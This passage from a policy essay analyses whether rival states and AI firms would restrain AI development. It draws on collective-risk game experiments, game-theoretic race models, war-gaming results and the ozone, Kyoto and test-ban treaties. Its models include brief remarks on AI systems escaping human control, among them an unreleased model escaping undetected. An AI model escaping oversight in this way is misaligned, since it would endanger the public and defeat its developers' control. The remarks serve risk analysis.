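No world government exists to make this calculation. Each country decides for itself, and it bears the full cost of its own limits while most of the benefit goes to others. For example, say that if ten equal countries all limited AI, each would lose 1% of its annual output, and the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 20 years' output would fall by 1 in 1,000. That reduction would be worth 2% of a year's output to each country, so all ten would gain. But if the ten contributed equally to the reduction, one country's limits would lower the probability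 by only 1 in 10,000, which would be worth 0.2% of a year's output to that country and cost it 1%. Each country would therefore prefer to let the other nine limit AI, and if they all reason this way, no country will limit it.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that tested this kind of problem with real money. They called the game the collective-risk social dilemma, and 30 groups of six students played it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which built on the same game, describes the rules. Each player began with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version.

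The fair share was €20 each. The table sets the success rates beside the average payoff from two simple strategies.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The players in the bottom row faced a 10% chance of loss and were better off keeping their money, so their refusal to pay agrees with the break-even rule. It does not show that people ignore unlikely disasters. The stakes in the game were too small to justify the cost, but a real catastrophe with a 10% probability could destroy far more than twice what prevention costs. The 90% version is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though every player would have gained an average of €16 from success.

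The players in that experiment could not talk to each other. In a later experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, also with groups of six, three players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds, which left them poor, while the other three had to pay nothing and stayed rich. Without communication, the rich kept paying less. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and many more groups avoided the loss. The announcements were not binding, so even unenforceable pledges can help when everyone already wants the same outcome.

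### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew exactly how much they had to collect, governments don't know how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, or how much restraint would prevent that. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested separately what happens when players don't know where the threshold for disaster is and when they don't know how much harm crossing it would do.

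In one experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, the group had to buy 150 chips, or each player lost €15. The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so avoiding this disaster meant buying at least 50 expensive ones. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

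In the version with unknown harm, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the version with an unknown danger line, the required number of chips could be anything from 100 to 200. A fourth version had both unknowns. A spinning wheel set the unknown values after everyone had paid.

When groups knew both the harm and the danger line, eight of the ten avoided disaster. When only the harm was uncertain, all ten did. When the danger line was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, whether or not the harm was also uncertain. Disaster was certain in 16 of those 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, where the spin of the wheel also resulted in disaster. Groups that knew the line bought about 150 chips on average, while those that did not bought fewer than 80.

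Each player's incentives explain the difference. If the line is at 150 and the others are buying their share, a player who drops the last five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15, so it makes sense to pay. Uncertainty about the harm changes little, because the average loss is still €15 and each player's chips still decide the outcome. When the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so the group gains if someone buys it, but the buyer loses money.

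Players were also more likely to keep their promises when they knew the line. Of those who knew it, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. Of those who knew the harm but not the line, 82% gave less than they had pledged. Their groups proposed higher targets than the others, apparently to encourage one another, and then fell much further short. The two groups that knew the line and still failed did so because a single player in each gave far less than promised, although the other nine kept the agreement.

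Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. Their model applies the break-even rule to a single player's last chip. If the range of possible danger lines is *W* chips wide, an extra chip lowers the probability of disaster by 1/*W*. A disaster loses the player €15, and an expensive chip has a net price of €0.95, so buying pays as long as 15/*W* is at least 0.95, or *W* is at most about 15.8. They ran the game with five ranges, all centred on 150 chips.

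| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break came between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the model predicted. The figures for the known line and the widest range are identical to those from 2012, so they probably come from the same games and should not count as a replication.

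### Replications

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) found the same basic effect in Australia, where 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. When players knew that the target was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% of groups collected $120. In two further versions, players learned halfway through that the range was narrower. A vague warning that the target lay between $84 and $156 raised the share to only 40%, while a precise warning, with a range from $108 to $132, raised it to 70%. With ten groups in each version, that last increase was not statistically significant, though payments clearly increased after the precise warning. Even with that warning, only 20% of groups collected the $132 that would have made them safe.

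The same team's later experiment, with 750 people playing online in groups of five, replicated the effect only in part. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell varied the share of the players' money needed to reach the target. When the target took half, all the groups that knew the line succeeded, and 80% of those that did not know it collected that amount too. Uncertainty did not reduce average payments, perhaps because the range was narrower than in earlier studies. When the target took three-quarters, 64% of groups succeeded with a known line and 28% with an unknown one. Some groups began with the easier target and learned halfway through that the line was much closer than they had thought. They paid more, but only 28% to 36% reached the harder target, depending on how precise the warning was. Hurlstone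 and colleagues conclude that a late warning may not be enough.

Knowing where the danger line is therefore seems to help most when people can afford to avoid crossing it. Even an uncertain line is better than none, since people in earlier experiments contributed more when they knew that a line existed somewhere. However, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), a commentary in Nature Climate Change, argues that in real politics tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or to serve as goals for governments.

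### From students to governments

Small-stakes games are better evidence about incentives than about how likely governments are to cooperate. The players were mostly students or online volunteers with a few euros, pounds or dollars at stake, and they had no voters or industries to satisfy. They also knew the range of possible danger lines and that every value in it was equally likely, while AI experts disagree about whether such a line exists. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that choosing amounts that match the real climate problem is extremely difficult, and the same is true of AI.

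Climate diplomacy offers some support from outside the laboratory. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments agreed on a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts too small to meet it. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment likewise proposed more than they pledged, and then gave less than they pledged. But governments had other reasons to promise too little, including the cost of replacing fossil fuels, so the resemblance does not prove that uncertainty was the cause.

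The collapse of cooperation also depended on the size of the loss. In the model, cooperation would have remained possible even with the widest range, from 100 to 200 chips, if each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. The loss from a catastrophe that killed most people would far exceed the cost of many limits on AI. Governments that fully believed in such a loss could have reason to hold back without knowing where the danger begins, as long as their own restraint made an appreciable difference. Wiener's account gives a reason to doubt that they would feel the full size of the loss.

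The players' willingness to buy cheap chips may carry over better. When the line was unknown, more than a third of players bought the ten chips they could get at the low price and no more. Governments that set up a hotline but decline to cap training behave similarly, though they may have other motives.

Unlike the players, governments can also inspect each other, restrict trade with those who refuse to take part, or pay them to join. But a player who gave nothing only saved money. A country that kept developing AI while its rivals held back might also gain a lasting economic or military lead, a temptation that none of these games included.

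## When does self-interest lead rivals to hold back?

When two rivals develop AI, both can hold back, both can race, or one can race while the other holds back. Nearly everyone who models this contest assumes that both rivals would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, because a mutual race is dangerous and may leave neither ahead. Modelers disagree about whether a rival would rather race past a careful opponent or hold back alongside it. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if each rival would rather race past the other, and a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, if each would rather hold back together.

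### Two dilemmas

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use payoff tables to argue that AI presents rivals with a trust dilemma. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper begins with the view it opposes, that AI presents a prisoner's dilemma. The figures below are one rival's payoffs, and the other rival faces the same table.

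| Prisoner's dilemma | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing has the higher payoff in both columns, so each rival races whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a rival that was certain the other would hold back would still do better by racing.

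| Trust dilemma | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Here each rival does best by doing what the other does. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each rival expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a rival does better on average by holding back if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the one-third threshold is an illustration, not an estimate.

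To get from one table to the other, they lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. That change alone would leave a prisoner's dilemma, since racing past a careful rival would still yield 4. They also lower that payoff to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because rivals who cooperate can work on safety together and are less likely to fight. A government that expects victory to bring world domination could accept everything they write about the dangers of a mutual race and still want to race. They might have lowered the payoff from racing alone further, because a system that escaped human control would harm a lone racer too, and their tables subtract nothing for that.

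Some company leaders describe their position as a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence of a trust dilemma, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its competitors to pause and would have good reason to say so.

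### A race against a safety threshold

The tables treat the danger as fixed and give neither side a chance to respond to the other. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early mathematical model in which developers chose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Competition pushed them to skimp on safety, and knowing more about their rivals' progress could make this worse. But each developer chose only once, so nobody could slow down in the hope that a rival would follow. The model also assumed that the harm from a catastrophe could never exceed the benefit of winning.

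*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 24 September 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. At any moment, each firm can set its speed of development anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing in step with the threshold.

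The firms face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both face the same hazard rate, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. The firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

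The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not. If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single "effective" hazard and compare that with the cutoffs.

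The lower cutoff comes from comparing a future in which both firms race with one in which both pace. If both race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. Each firm's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), because its own progress raises its profit and its rival's lowers it. But both also face the hazard. If the extra growth exceeds the hazard, racing together is worth more to each firm than pacing together. A firm can also secure at least the value of a mutual race by racing, whatever its rival does, so it would never accept less. When the risk is this low, even firms that trust each other completely won't cooperate, because they have nothing to gain from it.

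Above the lower cutoff, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about alone. If a leader that has reached the threshold slows down while a close rival keeps racing, the leader gives up extra growth of (1 − *g*)*a*, and the rival's progress still hurts it. In return, it gets only a short period of safety before the rival catches up. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, slowing down briefly is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, although lasting restraint by both firms would have been worth more. A short period of safety is worth the lost growth only above the upper cutoff, where the danger is greater.

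The zone where racing together and holding back together are both stable is a trust dilemma. Its width is (1 − *g*)*b*, which reflects the harm each firm's progress does to the other. Fiercer competition (a larger *b*) widens the zone by reducing its lower bound, because when each firm's progress mostly cancels the other's, racing together earns little and both have more reason to stop. This is surprising, since people often blame competition for the race.

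### Faster safety work, patience and the leader's sacrifice

Faster safety work reduces the danger directly, and it also lowers both cutoffs because firms gain less extra growth from racing. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race at a hazard of 0.4. At three-quarters of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same hazard could support pacing. At nine-tenths, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and perpetual racing is no longer stable. This last result holds when the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, a mutual race can remain stable even when safety work is almost as fast as development.

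Patience also gives a firm more reason to pace when the hazard grows as the firms pull further ahead of safety. The danger is then greatest later, and a firm that cares more about future profits gives that danger more weight. With a constant hazard, the danger is the same now and later, so patience has no effect on the cutoffs.

In the arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh construct, pacing also requires the leading firm to give up its lead. The leader slows down while the firm behind races to catch up, and both pace only once they are level. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to stop racing at that point. It would be hard to persuade American officials who count on staying ahead of China to do the same.

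The leader will not always wait, however. If capability is far ahead of safety, a pause means a long period without growth, during which the existing models remain dangerous. If the gap is large enough, the firms do better by continuing to race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start. In the example with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, if the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is a constant 0.9, two firms that are level would stop only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Delay can therefore make an agreement that was in both firms' interests at the start of a race no longer worthwhile for them.

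### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between building a model and releasing it. Until its release, the new model earns no profit, creates no danger and is hidden from the rival. A firm can therefore race in secret while its rival is still pacing. When the rival finds out, it races too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

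The same figures show how much difference the lag makes. Values here are multiples of a firm's starting rate of profit. Pacing forever is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, a mutual race is worth 1 ÷ (2 + 0.9), or about 0.345, so a firm whose cheating came to light immediately would lose by it. If the rival never found out, cheating would be worth 1 ÷ (1.5 + 0.9), or about 0.417, which is better than pacing. With a lag of length *L*, the value of cheating is between these two:

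0.417 − 0.072 × *e*^(−2.4*L*).

This reaches 0.40 when the lag *L* is about 0.61. A rival does better by pacing honestly if the lag is shorter than that, and by cheating if it is longer. The table shows the same calculation for other constant hazards.

| Hazard rate while racing | Chance of disaster within one unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | None |
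| 0.5 | 39% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 63% or more | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.6, the firms gain so little from pacing that the chance to race secretly, even very briefly, would end it. At 1.0, a firm would not benefit from cheating even if its rival never noticed, because the danger to itself would cancel the whole gain. The less dangerous both sides believe racing to be, the faster they must be able to detect it. More patient firms can tolerate a longer detection lag at the same hazard. If the discount rate were 2 instead of 3, pacing at a hazard of 0.9 would survive a lag of about 0.98. A mutual race remains a possible outcome at every lag, so fast detection does not guarantee restraint.

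These figures are in the model's own time units and are not forecasts. If one unit were a year, a lag of 0.61 would be about seven months, and if it were ten years, about six years. The rates would change too. A ten-year unit implies a hazard of 9% a year and firms that discount future profits at 30% a year. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *g* for AI companies. The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless and useless is also doubtful, because a developer can use it for research, and it could escape before anyone outside the company knew it existed. The general relationship is more useful than the figures. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models, one possible form of inspection.

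In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far such openness can replace trust. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm fears that its rival might never stop, however great the danger. They consider a technology so risky that both firms would stop at once if each knew the other would. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

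At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. This partly reconciles the model with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information can be harmful. Knowing about a rival's progress encourages restraint only if a firm can respond to it and the rival expects that response.

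### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. A state that pauses may still get there first. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if *W* = 1 and does as well as the winner if *W* = 0. *C* is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, relative to the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues, unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, allow *C* to be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe win does good. The model also includes the gap in capability between the two states and the uncertainty about who would win.

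Different combinations produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so damaging that each pauses even if the other races. Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

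Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They choose this figure because it lies between a median estimate of around 5% for extinction and researchers' higher estimates for a broader class of disasters, including a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes in an older survey. But those surveys did not cover the case where a state races to superintelligence and wins, so the 15% is a judgement.

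Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe would have to be to make a pause worthwhile. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). If one state pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 82% by racing, but it then faces a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing is better if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The table compares this threshold with the one for a 1% risk.

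| Risk if a racer wins | Cost *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1%, with a smaller gain in speed | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 1%, with the same gain in speed | 38 | 171 |

The two rows for 1% differ because the model links speed to danger. A state that cuts safety by only 1% also gains little speed, so racing raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 52.5%. That link makes sense when comparing a reckless race with a careful one, but a sceptic who thinks the same race is less dangerous would expect the full gain in speed at a much lower risk. For the sceptic, even a mutual pause makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least 38 times as bad as winning is good.

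Whether 38 is a high threshold depends on what the government thinks it would win or lose. Much of the argument over limits is about how those stakes compare with a catastrophe. If winning meant a few years of faster growth, human extinction would easily be more than 38 times as bad. But if a government regards defeat by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction, *C* is small, and the government will race even at a risk of 15%.

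The gap between the states also matters. If *C* is 3, two level states would be in a trust dilemma. But if one state were far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both raced, it would pause whatever its rival did, because it could slow down and still have a good chance of winning. The state behind would race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also slows down while the follower races, but the follower stops once the two are level. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state decides only once, so the follower cannot stop later. They list this as a limitation.

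### How much would the winner gain?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals have more reason to hold back when the winner's advantage (*W*) is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 and the risk is 15%, a mutual pause is justified when a catastrophe would be at least 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win has almost the same effect. The case for a pause therefore depends a good deal on whether the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others.

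Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt, for several reasons, that a country could get far enough ahead in AI to overwhelm its rivals. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with only today's models but not one whose models were slightly behind. If so, a country would need a large lead, which is hard to build and keep. Catching up with the frontier may take less effort than advancing it, partly because followers can train on the leader's outputs. AI companies also cannot yet stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. And a country about to fall hopelessly behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

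The most serious objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view is that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous one. They reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, leaving no country with the advantage. They accept that none of these points is conclusive. Better security could protect a lead, and nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Another difficulty for their case is that if rivals can copy a frontier model within months, a country gains less by racing, but its progress also brings everyone else closer to the danger.

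A government's choice depends on the advantage it expects. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he is describing something close to *W* = 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that at most one party could win, and that this might not be the United States. This is a good reply to anyone who treats victory as certain, but a government that fears losing everything may race even with poor odds.

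Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country that races persuades its rival that it must race too, so the belief in a race can be self-fulfilling. They do not say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would do so regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. In July 2025, they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. Trump's more recent statements make it harder for Chinese officials to believe that the United States is not racing.

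### More players and less agreement

Both models have only two players. With more players, a single racer is enough to endanger everyone, and Roussel and colleagues expect a stable moratorium to become less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will stop in time extends to more than two firms only if each sees immediately when another stops. A country is not a single player either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration can favour short-term gains over the country's lasting interests because it has an election to win. It would also have to restrain several companies that compete with each other as well as with China.

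The models also assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose that, in the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The first would like to pace, but the second, being less worried, thinks it would earn more from a mutual race and will block any agreement to pace. Sceptics and concerned experts give estimates of AI risk by 2100 that differ by a factor of more than 100, so governments that listen to different experts could easily end up in this position.

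Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite public statements by leading researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show that more people are worried, but they are weak evidence of how governments would weigh catastrophe against defeat, because a government gives up far less by signing a declaration or opening a safety institute than it would by giving up the lead in AI.

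### How people play

Experiments can test whether people respond to danger as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

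The researchers had predicted that players would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The clearest pattern was imitation, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, much like the lagging state in Subversion, though this result depended on the statistical model.

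The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need a fresh test. Reckless players also endangered only their own winnings, so the game lacked the shared interest in avoiding disaster that the case for mutual restraint depends on. Still, the imitation fits a trust dilemma well. If governments behave in the same way, one side's visible restraint could influence the other more than a new estimate of the danger would.

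Longer role-playing games model the politics more closely. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they report on in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, in teams that represented the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, teams divided their research effort and chose policies, and they could keep some of their moves secret.

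Teams rarely held back, even though many players worked on AI or were training to. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and teams often defected from these agreements. After a treaty, the organisers privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In almost every game, they also offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Company teams often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves.

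In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader. These outcomes are consistent with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about lasting dominance and their warning that a country about to lose may use force.

The results are not a reliable forecast. The organisers designed the game, judged many of the moves and then drew the lessons from memory, having filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules set conditions for winning, and dice determined whether the final AI system was safe. Gambling was also easier because nobody's life was at stake. Finally, the game had a last turn, after which no rival could respond, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves partly because they expect rivals to respond.

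Even so, the organisers' lessons from successful games fit the models. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on rigorous verification. The organisers also came to believe that agreements often had to guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their independence, whoever developed the technology first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such a guarantee reduces *W*, because a state has less reason to race if it expects to survive coming second.

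## Why did states accept limits on other rare or distant dangers?

Governments have faced similar choices outside the laboratory, with real industries and arsenals at stake, and historians know some of those decisions in detail. The cases below differ in what officials feared, who bore the burden of restraint, what each side could check, and what finally determined the decision.

### Ozone and climate

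In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the upper atmosphere and would destroy the ozone there, which blocks harmful sunlight. Losing it would cause more skin cancer. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and richer countries agreed in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases. Both problems were slow and hard to reverse, and no country could solve either alone. Yet the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, while no senator publicly supported ratifying Kyoto.

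In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) attributes the difference mainly to what each treaty offered Americans. He compares estimates from the time, in billions of dollars.

| For the United States | Montreal, with other parties | Montreal's cuts, alone | Kyoto, with other parties | Kyoto's cuts, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
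| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Montreal's benefits were 170 times its costs, so by the break-even rule the treaty was worth the expense if the science had more than about a 0.6% chance of being right. An official who put that chance at only 1% should still have supported it. Kyoto's benefits to the United States would have had to be 27 times larger to cover its costs.

The United States was therefore in the position on ozone that Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony, where a country gains from restraint whatever others do. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. On climate, these figures imply that Americans would have lost from Kyoto even if every party had complied, so the United States was not even in a prisoner's dilemma.

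The United States still needed other countries to protect the ozone layer. Its Environmental Protection Agency expected half the layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the Montreal Protocol. Acting alone would have done little more than delay the loss. To bring in poorer countries, the treaty let them increase their CFC use for ten years before cutting it and set up a fund to help them. It also included the threat of trade sanctions.

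Kyoto had no such sanctions and required no cuts from China or India. Sunstein cites one estimate that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. The expected American cost of $325 billion exceeded the net cost to the whole world, $217 billion, because Russia and Eastern Europe would have earned money by selling emission permits.

European governments at first resisted action on ozone. Britain, France and Italy wanted to "wait and learn", and Britain had a large CFC producer to protect. In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This "hole" alarmed the public before it had visibly harmed anyone. In Washington, a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the administration by finding that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. American chemical companies, which expected to sell substitutes, had also come to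 support international controls.

Skin cancer probably made the danger of ozone depletion easier to grasp, because many people knew someone with cancer even though nobody had seen an ozone layer collapse. That familiarity reduced the effect of Wiener's unavailability heuristic, the tendency to neglect dangers without familiar examples.

Sunstein's figures call for some caution. The ozone estimate counts deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gives distant lives considerable weight. The Kyoto estimates come from William Nordhaus and a colleague, and would be more favorable if they gave more weight to the future or to catastrophic warming. Magraw (2008) objects in a reply, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, that the comparison plays down differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein himself stresses that he is describing what officials believed,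 and that two cases cannot support a general law. But even if either benefit estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, Montreal's benefits to the United States would still have exceeded its costs, while Kyoto's would not.

He wrongly predicted that most members of the European Union would miss their Kyoto targets. The countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying permits. The recession after 2008 helped, and many of the targets had been easy. Russia, for instance, had promised only to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, and they were already about 30% below it.

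### The Partial Test Ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but permits them underground. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts the years of failed talks before it. The main obstacle was inspection. American military leaders feared that Moscow would test in secret, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be spies.

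In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated, but the talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane in 1960. In September 1961 President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only, a ban that would require no inspectors. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. In 1962 four countries carried out a record 178 tests.

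The 1963 treaty was close to the offer that Moscow had rejected two years earlier. Two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to two or three inspections a year, but Washington wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the concession and proposed a partial ban instead. He compared American assurances about inspectors to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. With no inspections to negotiate, the two sides finished in ten days.

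The crisis clearly affected Kennedy. Glenn Seaborg, who led the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that it left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). But both superpowers had also just completed large series of tests, so they gave up less by pausing atmospheric tests than they would have in 1961. Radioactive fallout was already causing harm, and the public wanted it to stop. The treaty is therefore only partly an example of governments acting against a rare danger.

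The ban covered tests that each side could already detect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the parties agreed that their own monitoring systems were good enough to detect tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. They left out underground tests, where they could not agree on inspections or on the reliability of automatic seismic stations.

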